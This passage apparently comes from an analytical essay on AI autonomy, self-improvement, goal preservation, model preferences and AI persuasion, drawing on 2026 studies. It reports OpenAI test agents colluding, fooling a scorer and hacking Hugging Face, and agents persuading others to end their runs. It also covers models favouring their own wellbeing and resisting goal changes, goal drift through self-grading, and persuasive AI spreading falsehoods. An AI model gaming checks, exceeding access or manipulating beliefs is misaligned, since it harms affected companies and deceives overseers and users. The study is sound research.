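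Anthropic's formal safety assessments are more cautious. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and had not crossed the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI. Both findings are compatible with the index, because a model can do most of the work on many individual tasks without being able to replace the person who assigns them.

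Such assessments have had weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

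In the same month as Anthropic's index, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

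Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Each researcher was also running more experiments than before, but their supply of computing power had grown considerably, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

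Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn such evidence into a test. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and ask how much each extra point must raise research productivity for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the return to research is about 1. Data on past models give 6.5 for the response of ability to efficiency. If x is the gain in research productivity per point, the condition is:

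1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15, or 15%

To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of the earlier period had not shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that it had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

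That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. They also cite a newer estimate, for the whole training process, of a tenfold improvement every year. Changing only that figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably also grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. In a METR note (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

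Part of the public argument is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to METR's note, some people use the term for any feedback from a model to its successors, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Tom's Hardware reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called an earlier Anthropic report on the subject a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself. He is right that the two are different, but under the model of Cunningham and colleagues, faster coding could contribute to an acceleration while people were still in charge. In that model, a system that needed no people could also slow down if ideas became harder to find.

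*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because the evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures from 2026 show that AI now does a large share of the work of building AI, but not that each round of development is making the next one faster.

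They also contain no sign of a machine choosing the purpose of the research. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. This is directed autonomy on a very large scale. Models may take over more of these decisions, although choosing the best experiment for a given purpose is still choosing a means. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which an Anthropic model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

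### Whether a goal survives the redesign

If AI systems did take over the design of their successors, they would have to decide what those successors should pursue. The finality argument applies here too, because a system that judges its options by its present goal will favor a successor that has the same goal. Suppose our shipping system, whose goal is now its weather record, runs 1,000 weather stations. It could build a successor that would run 3,000, or a far more capable one that would close them all and make stamps. It should build the first, since it judges both by its present goal.

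Everitt and colleagues, whose chess example showed when an agent would tamper with its own goal, included this kind of redesign in their model. At every step the agent can install a new policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, so in effect it can appoint a successor each time it acts. The three types of agent from the chess example would do this differently:

- The hedonistic agent, which scores the future by its later utility function, would appoint a successor that gives every outcome a perfect score. In the worst case the successor would care only about surviving to go on collecting that score, and people might find it hard to stop.
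- The ignorant agent, which overlooks the effect on its own behaviour, might appoint a successor that works badly, or damage its own circuits, without seeing any loss.
- The realistic agent would appoint only successors that serve the original goal as well as it does.

Only the third, the realistic agent, reliably preserves its goal, and the proof covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. For example, a realistic chess program could delete everything it knew about an opening it never plays. This wouldn't hurt its play unless someone else made the first few moves and then handed back the game. Everitt and colleagues also note that a realistic agent might remove its own tendency to explore, because trying uncertain actions usually lowers the score it expects. It would then keep its goal but might never correct its mistaken beliefs about the world.

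Their model assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. Without that knowledge, an agent might gamble with its goal. Suppose the shipping system isn't sure that the successor with 3,000 stations would share its goal, and expects no stations at all if it doesn't. If the system cares only about the average result, it should build the successor whenever the chance of a shared goal is above one in three. At a 90% chance, building the successor gives an average of 2,700 stations, compared with 1,000 without it. But if the system and its successors take the same gamble ten times, the chance that the goal survives them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

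A system's drive to preserve its goal is therefore weaker protection than it first appears, even for people who gave the first system a good goal. The same calculation could also stop the self-improvement loop, because a system that put the chance of its goal surviving below one in three would refuse to build the successor, however much computing power it had. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but did not address whether it would choose to.

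### Goals without a written utility function

The proofs concern agents with an explicit utility function, which an agent could copy into its successor as a line of code. Today's most capable systems have no such function. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can identify which ones contain the goal. A system that designed its successor's training could pass on examples and grades, but the successor would form its own goal from them, as the delivery robot did from its green doors.

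Self-improvement could make goals drift unintentionally. Suppose a model that aims to give accurate medical advice trains a more capable successor by grading its answers. The first model can mark down only the errors it detects, so the successor may learn to avoid detectable errors instead of all errors. When the successor grades the next model, it may reward answers that look right, because it learned to value them. After several rounds, the models could be giving persuasive and dangerous advice, even though each one trained its successor as well as it could.

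Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out. In their framework, an agent that learns in the ordinary way follows a single policy throughout, so its learning does not count as self-modification. They also leave out cases where someone else changes the agent, as companies do now when they retrain their models.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if systems can fully build their own successors, it becomes much more important to monitor them and shape their behaviour. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's warning that misalignment, which current models show only occasionally, could become more frequent and harder to explain once models build their successors. This is a prediction rather than a measured trend. Developers can counter drift by testing each version and discarding the bad ones, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help, since they could study safety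 as well as capability. Raj reports that during one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power it used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power.

A fast loop would also leave less time for testing. Suppose people need two months to check a new system's goals. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took 0.7 times as long as the one before, the seventh would take only 1.4 months. Developers could make every new version wait for its test, but then testing would limit the pace and the acceleration would end. Or they could leave the testing to AI systems whose own goals had come out of the same process.

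## What present systems show

Present AI systems routinely choose their own sub-goals. There is some evidence that training also leaves them with goals nobody intended, but very little that any system has examined its final goal and replaced it. A system has not necessarily chosen its own final goal just because it stays busy without being asked, gives consistent answers about its preferences, or breaks rules during a task.

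### Acting without a trigger

In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tries to measure self-directed behaviour separately from ability. He points out that a system could replace whole departments of a company and still do nothing until someone gave it a task. His scale rates systems at one of six levels on each of seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, persistence over time, use of the environment, social behaviour, creative work, self-awareness and goal formation.

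| Level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Nothing without direct input |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts to explicit triggers |
| 2 | Conditioned | Follows fixed rules or schedules |
| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within set limits |
| 4 | Self-directed | Starts activity from its internal state and sets sub-goals |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals |

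Level 5 in goal formation is close to full autonomy, because the system would have to define its own core purpose and override any assigned task that conflicted with that purpose.

Every dimension gets two scores, one for when a user has engaged the system and one for when it is idle. To score a 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every trigger, including user messages, scheduled jobs and events in the surroundings, and watches whether the system's internal state still produces activity. An assistant that sends a news digest at seven every morning is at level 2, and one that warns its owner about an approaching storm is at level 3. An assistant that returned to a question it had left unresolved last week, with no schedule or event to prompt it, would pass.

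A self-directed program still needs something to make it run, even if it's only a clock. Presgraves doesn't count a clock as a trigger if it only gives the system computing time and nobody could predict the resulting activity from the clock's rule. A clock that wakes the system every hour to act on whatever its current state produces may meet this condition, but a rule to post a quotation every hour does not.

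In July 2026 he published scores for six systems:

| System | Type | Average when engaged | Average when idle | Goal formation when idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | Companion | 3.71 | 3.86 | 4 |
| Hermes Agent | Task agent | 2.43 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Manus | Task agent | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Task agent | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Siri | Assistant | 1.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | Assistant | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0 |

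The three task agents scored 2.3 to 2.4 when engaged and 0.6 to 1.9 when idle. Everything they did while idle was scheduled, including Hermes's nightly self-improvement cycle. Only Airi passed the Idle-Gap Test, and no system reached level 5 on any measure.

Presgraves developed Airi and was the only rater. He scored it after about eleven months of direct interaction, but scored the other five mainly from public documents, published system prompts and the products' known behaviour. He acknowledges both problems, and adds that people readily attribute intentions even to simple programs. Airi's result also depends on his rule about clocks, because a timer regularly wakes Airi. He writes that a rater who rejected the rule would cap the affected scores at 2. Capping all six of Airi's idle 4s would lower its average from 3.86 to about 2.1, not far above Hermes's.

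The contrast between busy and idle task agents is more credible than Airi's score because it follows from how companies build these products. But the Idle-Gap Test measures whether activity persists, not whose goal it serves. The robot arm that chose its own practice tasks based on its learning progress might pass if left running, even though its designers wrote the rule it used to choose. The test can also miss a dangerous system, since an agent that does nothing between tasks may vigorously pursue an unintended goal once it has a task.

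### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and recorded what they did. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles. When a cycle ended, the program immediately restarted the agent with its earlier messages and a note it had written to itself. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but not start a conversation.

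The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, began by reading about ant colonies, then designed a search algorithm based on them and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, but it found four bugs by reading through the code. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong and designed a better experiment. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

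The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and does not take them as evidence of self-awareness. He also asked each model to rate how much conscious experience the agents had, from 1 to 10. Ratings of the same agent's record could range from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

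The agents still had some instructions. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that studied ants was therefore choosing a sub-goal of exploring, which is the second rung of the ladder of autonomy. The regularity of the choices suggests something closer to the third rung, in which goals are generated from fixed motivations, except that training, not an engineer, had produced these tendencies. None of the agents rejected exploration and switched itself off, though the loop would have restarted any that did.

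An agent with more freedom to act still had its choices shaped in advance. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. With no task specified, the agent chose one from built-in routines for inspecting the computer and improving itself. A policy allowed it to make tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, spend money or make destructive changes. This directed autonomy is useful, but the agent would not pass the Idle-Gap Test because the session would not have begun without the absence trigger.

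### Whether models have consistent preferences

A system could have goals that never show when it is idle. To look for such goals, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

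They then tested whether a utility function could account for the choices. Their model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a language model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose the averages are 1.0 for the parrot and 0.4 for property rights, and both variances are 0.18. The averages differ by 0.6, and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.6, so the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

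Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted new choices better for larger models. If the choices were random, no set of utilities would predict them well. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models' preferences formed such a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

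Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers fitted a curve to the value of different quantities of the same thing:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N might be the number of lives saved in one country. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra life count for less than the one before. Comparing the curves for two countries gives an exchange rate between lives in each. OpenAI's model GPT-4o valued one life in Japan at roughly ten in the United States. The same method suggested that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny favouring any country if asked directly. Presumably nobody at OpenAI intended these preferences, so if they were goals, they would belong on the fourth rung, with the goals a machine acquires unintentionally in training.

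### How the answers shift

Critics doubt that the choices reveal anything so fixed. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, studied tests of which cultures' values a model shares, and found the results highly unstable when the question format changed. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites several studies in which models' judgements varied with the order of the options or the surface form of the question. It proposes that a model's answers may mix several rankings instead of expressing one. Mixing rankings can produce a cycle even when each ranking is consistent. If a model answers a third of the time from A-B-C, a third from B-C-A and a third from C-A-B, it will usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

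Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Besides swapping the options, they rephrased the questions and translated them into seven languages, and the preferences remained coherent. But every version still asked the model a bare question about what it preferred.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task around the question. Models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task. Across 1.2 million choices by five models, changing the task altered the answers far more than paraphrasing did. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. The researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and trait, and the answers differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Even on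 factual traits such as life expectancy, the figure was 31%.

When the five models ranked 50 outcomes, broad categories stayed in roughly the same order, but outcomes within a category moved around. The exchange rates changed most, by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could change a rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life to about four for one, or to about 25 for one.

The formula for the curves helps explain why exchange rates are so fragile. If two curves have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to a power equal to the difference between their b values divided by a. With a at 0.5, a change of only 0.45 in one b multiplies the rate by about 2.5, yet it might not alter a single position in the overall ranking. A model's ranking can therefore be fairly reliable even when its exchange rates, which are the most quotable numbers, are not.

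Results from Trhlik and colleagues also suggest that preferences may not become firmer as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they tested, was the most sensitive to its task, with significant shifts in 33 of 60 comparisons, against 15 for a small Llama model. A more capable model may adapt more to what it is writing, as a person does when writing a news report or a joke. If so, a developer who tested its preferences with questions outside any task would learn less about how it behaves when doing tasks.

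### Preferences that do not motivate

A stable preference would still not be a goal, because a system with a goal acts to bring something about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the choice experiments with religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices predicted about 94% of the rest.

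They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a named country. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked highly and another for an outcome it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two without seeing which outcome each version was for.

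The versions written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. Better work was possible on these tasks, since versions won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well and 61.2% when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Training can therefore make a model respond to the consequences of its work, but the preferences in the choice experiments did not have this effect.

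Preferences may still affect behaviour despite this result, because a model might not have believed in the sponsor, and effort is only one way to serve an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study from 2026 in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. A model that recommends one charity over another could influence where a lot of money goes without trying harder. For now, the exchange rates are better evidence of bias in what models choose than of hidden objectives they work towards.

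### Self-preservation and goal-guarding

According to the finality argument, an agent will object to losing its goals. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this objection in models' stated preferences. If a model gave one outcome a utility of 2.0 and another 0.5, they added an option in which the model's future self would prefer the second. The severity of this reversal is the difference between the two utilities, 1.5. They then measured whether models rated severe reversals lower than mild ones. Larger models did so more.

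This matches how the realistic chess program would judge a change to its goal. But the models were only rating descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues state that the results do not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. They also found that models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion, while the more capable models tended to strongly oppose gaining power by force. We would not expect that opposition from instrumental convergence alone, and it probably comes from training.

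Trhlik and colleagues found that choices about self-preservation were among those that changed most with the surrounding task. A model that rated its own survival highly when asked without any context might rate it differently while drafting a news article.

In Szeider's 18 runs, agents without a task showed no sign of a survival drive. None asked for more abilities, tried to continue beyond the end of its session, or complained about existing in short cycles. This is weak reassurance, because the agents could do little except store notes and send messages, and ten cycles is a short time. They also had no project that a shutdown would have ruined. Instrumental convergence predicts self-preservation mainly when an agent has something left to achieve, so agents working on a difficult task provide a better test.

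### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

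OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings, and Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, summarises them in a post with the same title. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent days researching together how to fool it.

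The attack grew out of that research. The investigators analysed the reasoning that agents wrote before joining, and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it. Other agents hoped to find the solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain shared computing infrastructure and login credentials. The agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

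Most of this fits the second rung. An agent had to pass the test, which seemed to require fooling the scorer, and for that it needed information that it thought it might find at Hugging Face. An assignment was enough to make the agents seek information and resources that would help with it, even without any ambition of their own.

The fourth rung explains the cheating better. OpenAI wanted the agents to show their skill at security problems, but many of them aimed to get a passing score by any means. If they had known that the scorer was not looking for cheats, they would have had little reason to study it, and the attack might not have happened. But that knowledge would not have made them solve the problems honestly. Unlike the thermostat with the faulty sensor, they seem to have had the wrong goal as well as a wrong belief. It could also be argued that the agents interpreted a badly designed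 assignment literally, which would put them back on the second rung, and one week's record is not enough to settle the question.

Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Agents recruited other agents to deliberately end their own runs so that the group could learn from the result. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently let the others persuade it to attempt an experiment that would make it fail. An agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing from this. Some agents thought they were already certain to be disqualified, so they had little to lose by helping, but they still needed a reason to help. Nobody had assigned them the goal of serving the group. It may have come from training, from habits of cooperation in the human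 writing they had learned from, or from the agents persuading each other.

These sacrifices are also evidence against a general drive for self-preservation. The agents would end their own runs when that served a purpose.

The published findings show no sign of the fifth rung. The agents invented an organisation and a strategy, but none is described as asking whether passing the test was worthwhile and adopting another purpose. At least one agent stayed out of the attack because it considered it malicious, which shows that a value from training could outweigh the task. This is an ordinary result of having several values and doesn't require an agent to choose a new one.

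The evidence has serious gaps. Greenblatt notes that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has stated that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of the activity, and the investigators could not question it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and that model itself accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the incident. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found this AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators saw no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one. The reasons an agent writes down may also not be the real causes of what it does.

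### Whether misalignment is a sign of autonomy

Milton Mueller, who considers AGI an illusion, argues that AI systems misbehave in tests because of a gap between what their developers wanted and what they built, not because the systems are becoming autonomous. He thinks developers can correct this gap as engineers correct other faults.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports his argument about autonomy. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had an assignment. The vast majority of them, if not all, had started with tasks from the same OpenAI test, and the attack would probably not have happened without it. In experiments, models choose consistently but don't work harder for what they choose. Agents with no task write programs and philosophy. His argument is weaker on unintended goals from training. The agents that failed on purpose to benefit the group may already have had such goals.

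His confidence in correction is less well supported. The Indian Express reports that the agents had hacked through several systems over two months without anyone realising before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had a warning when the agents used one internal service so heavily that it broke down. The company investigated and locked the service down, but did not yet understand the scale of what was happening. ITPro quotes its admission that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

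OpenAI eventually found the problem, shut down the main model, and promised to isolate its agents better, limit their internet access more tightly and monitor their reasoning more. Mueller could fairly say that engineering normally improves this way after an accident. But most of these measures only restrict what an agent can access. They would stop an agent that pursues a passing score by any means from breaking into another company, but they wouldn't change its goal. To remove the goal, developers would have to know how training produced it.

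The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated to find the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Developers would not need these investigations if they already knew how to correct the cause.

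Correction also depends on people being able to see what went wrong, and the records are now so large that they depend on AI to do this. The investigators judged a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that he had no strong reason to think the models helping him would sabotage the work, but did not expect this to remain true. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident, in which seven hundred agents attacked a company to do better in a test, felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with incidents six months earlier. This is a personal impression, not a measurement, and it does not assume that the agents had chosen their own purpose.

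## Influence on what people believe

The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked computers and also influenced each other. The others apparently persuaded one agent to fail its own test. An AI system whose objective was to change a law would have to influence people. It could argue for the change, or slant the advice and drafts people ask it for. It would also gain if people relied on its judgement so heavily that they stopped using their own.

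All of these effects on belief could happen without a system that sets its own goals. A political party could use an AI system to persuade people, training can give a system a slant that nobody intended, and people can depend on a system that has no aims.

### Persuasion in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled and well-paid human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterwards.

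| Persuader | Number | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To give them every advantage, the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

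The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

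An AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with the AI to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation.

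Changing people's opinions and getting them to act may also require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. A shift in opinion may therefore not reliably predict how many people will vote differently.

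### What makes it persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and much larger experiment on what makes AI persuasive. In it, 19 models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one point to the persuasive effect, although many people fear that AI will tailor arguments to each person's weaknesses. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

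Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a leading commercial model of the time, so an organisation would not need the most advanced AI to run a persuasive one.

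The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. People did not filter out the falsehoods. In the 2026 contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied.

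Research on conspiracy theories once suggested that the truth might have an advantage. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to theories about events that were still unfolding, and *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) extended it to people who thought the AI was human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are machines. Special trust in computers therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect.

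Conversations with a model can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and nearly as effectively.

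The researchers also found that a second conversation correcting the false claims brought belief below where it had started. Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Arguing for a theory had little effect on what participants wrote in mock social media posts, whereas arguing against one improved them considerably.

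In all these experiments, researchers chose the AI's position. Choosing its own position would not make an AI more persuasive, because the effect depends on how much information it supplies. But the AI could also choose the subject, and every copy could argue for the same position for years. For example, a popular chatbot with the shipping system's goal of a complete weather record could argue for public spending on satellites whenever the budget came up, and no campaign manager could stop it. A party that paid for the same arguments could be just as consistent, though voters could hold it responsible if they found out. If many organisations ran persuasive chatbots for their own purposes, some of the arguments would offset each other.

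An AI's own goal could also make the safeguards less reliable. The instruction to use only accurate information worked because the model followed it, but an AI with its own goal might not follow it if false claims served that goal better.

### Advice and writing help

People who would refuse to argue with a chatbot may still not notice its influence when it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant changed both the opinions these people expressed in their posts and their answers in a survey afterwards.

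*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 paper led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on autocomplete, which suggests the next few words as someone types. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly as large as the AI's immediate effect in the contest with the debaters. The survey after the writing task doesn't show how long the shift would last.

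Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that an AI assistant's biased writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes even when they were warned of the bias, and that the suggestions had more effect than reading a prepared argument. The researchers attribute this to people adopting a view more readily when they write it themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that even people who did not accept the suggested text moved towards the AI's position.

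The researchers in these experiments made the assistants biased on purpose, but ordinary models may be biased too. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models write social media posts from people's arguments or polish existing posts, a service LinkedIn offers its users. It describes biases in a particular direction. Such edits could mislead readers even if the writer's opinion stayed the same. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), which draws on political paragraphs by 2,939 writers, found that AI help distorted how readers saw both the writers and their views. If enough people used the same tool, everyone could get a false idea of what others thought.

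A model can slant what people believe without having a goal of its own, but a goal would make the slant consistent. An ordinary model might lean one way on taxes and the other way on prisons, and its successor might reverse both. The chatbot with the weather goal would lean the same way on anything that affected its record, whether it was helping with a student's essay, a councillor's speech or a letter to a newspaper. It could be fair about everything else.

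As with the delivery robot and its green door, a change of circumstances could show whether the slant serves a goal. If ocean buoys replaced satellites as the best way to record the weather, a chatbot with that goal would start to favour buoys, but one that had only picked up a bias towards satellites in training would not.

### Handing over judgement

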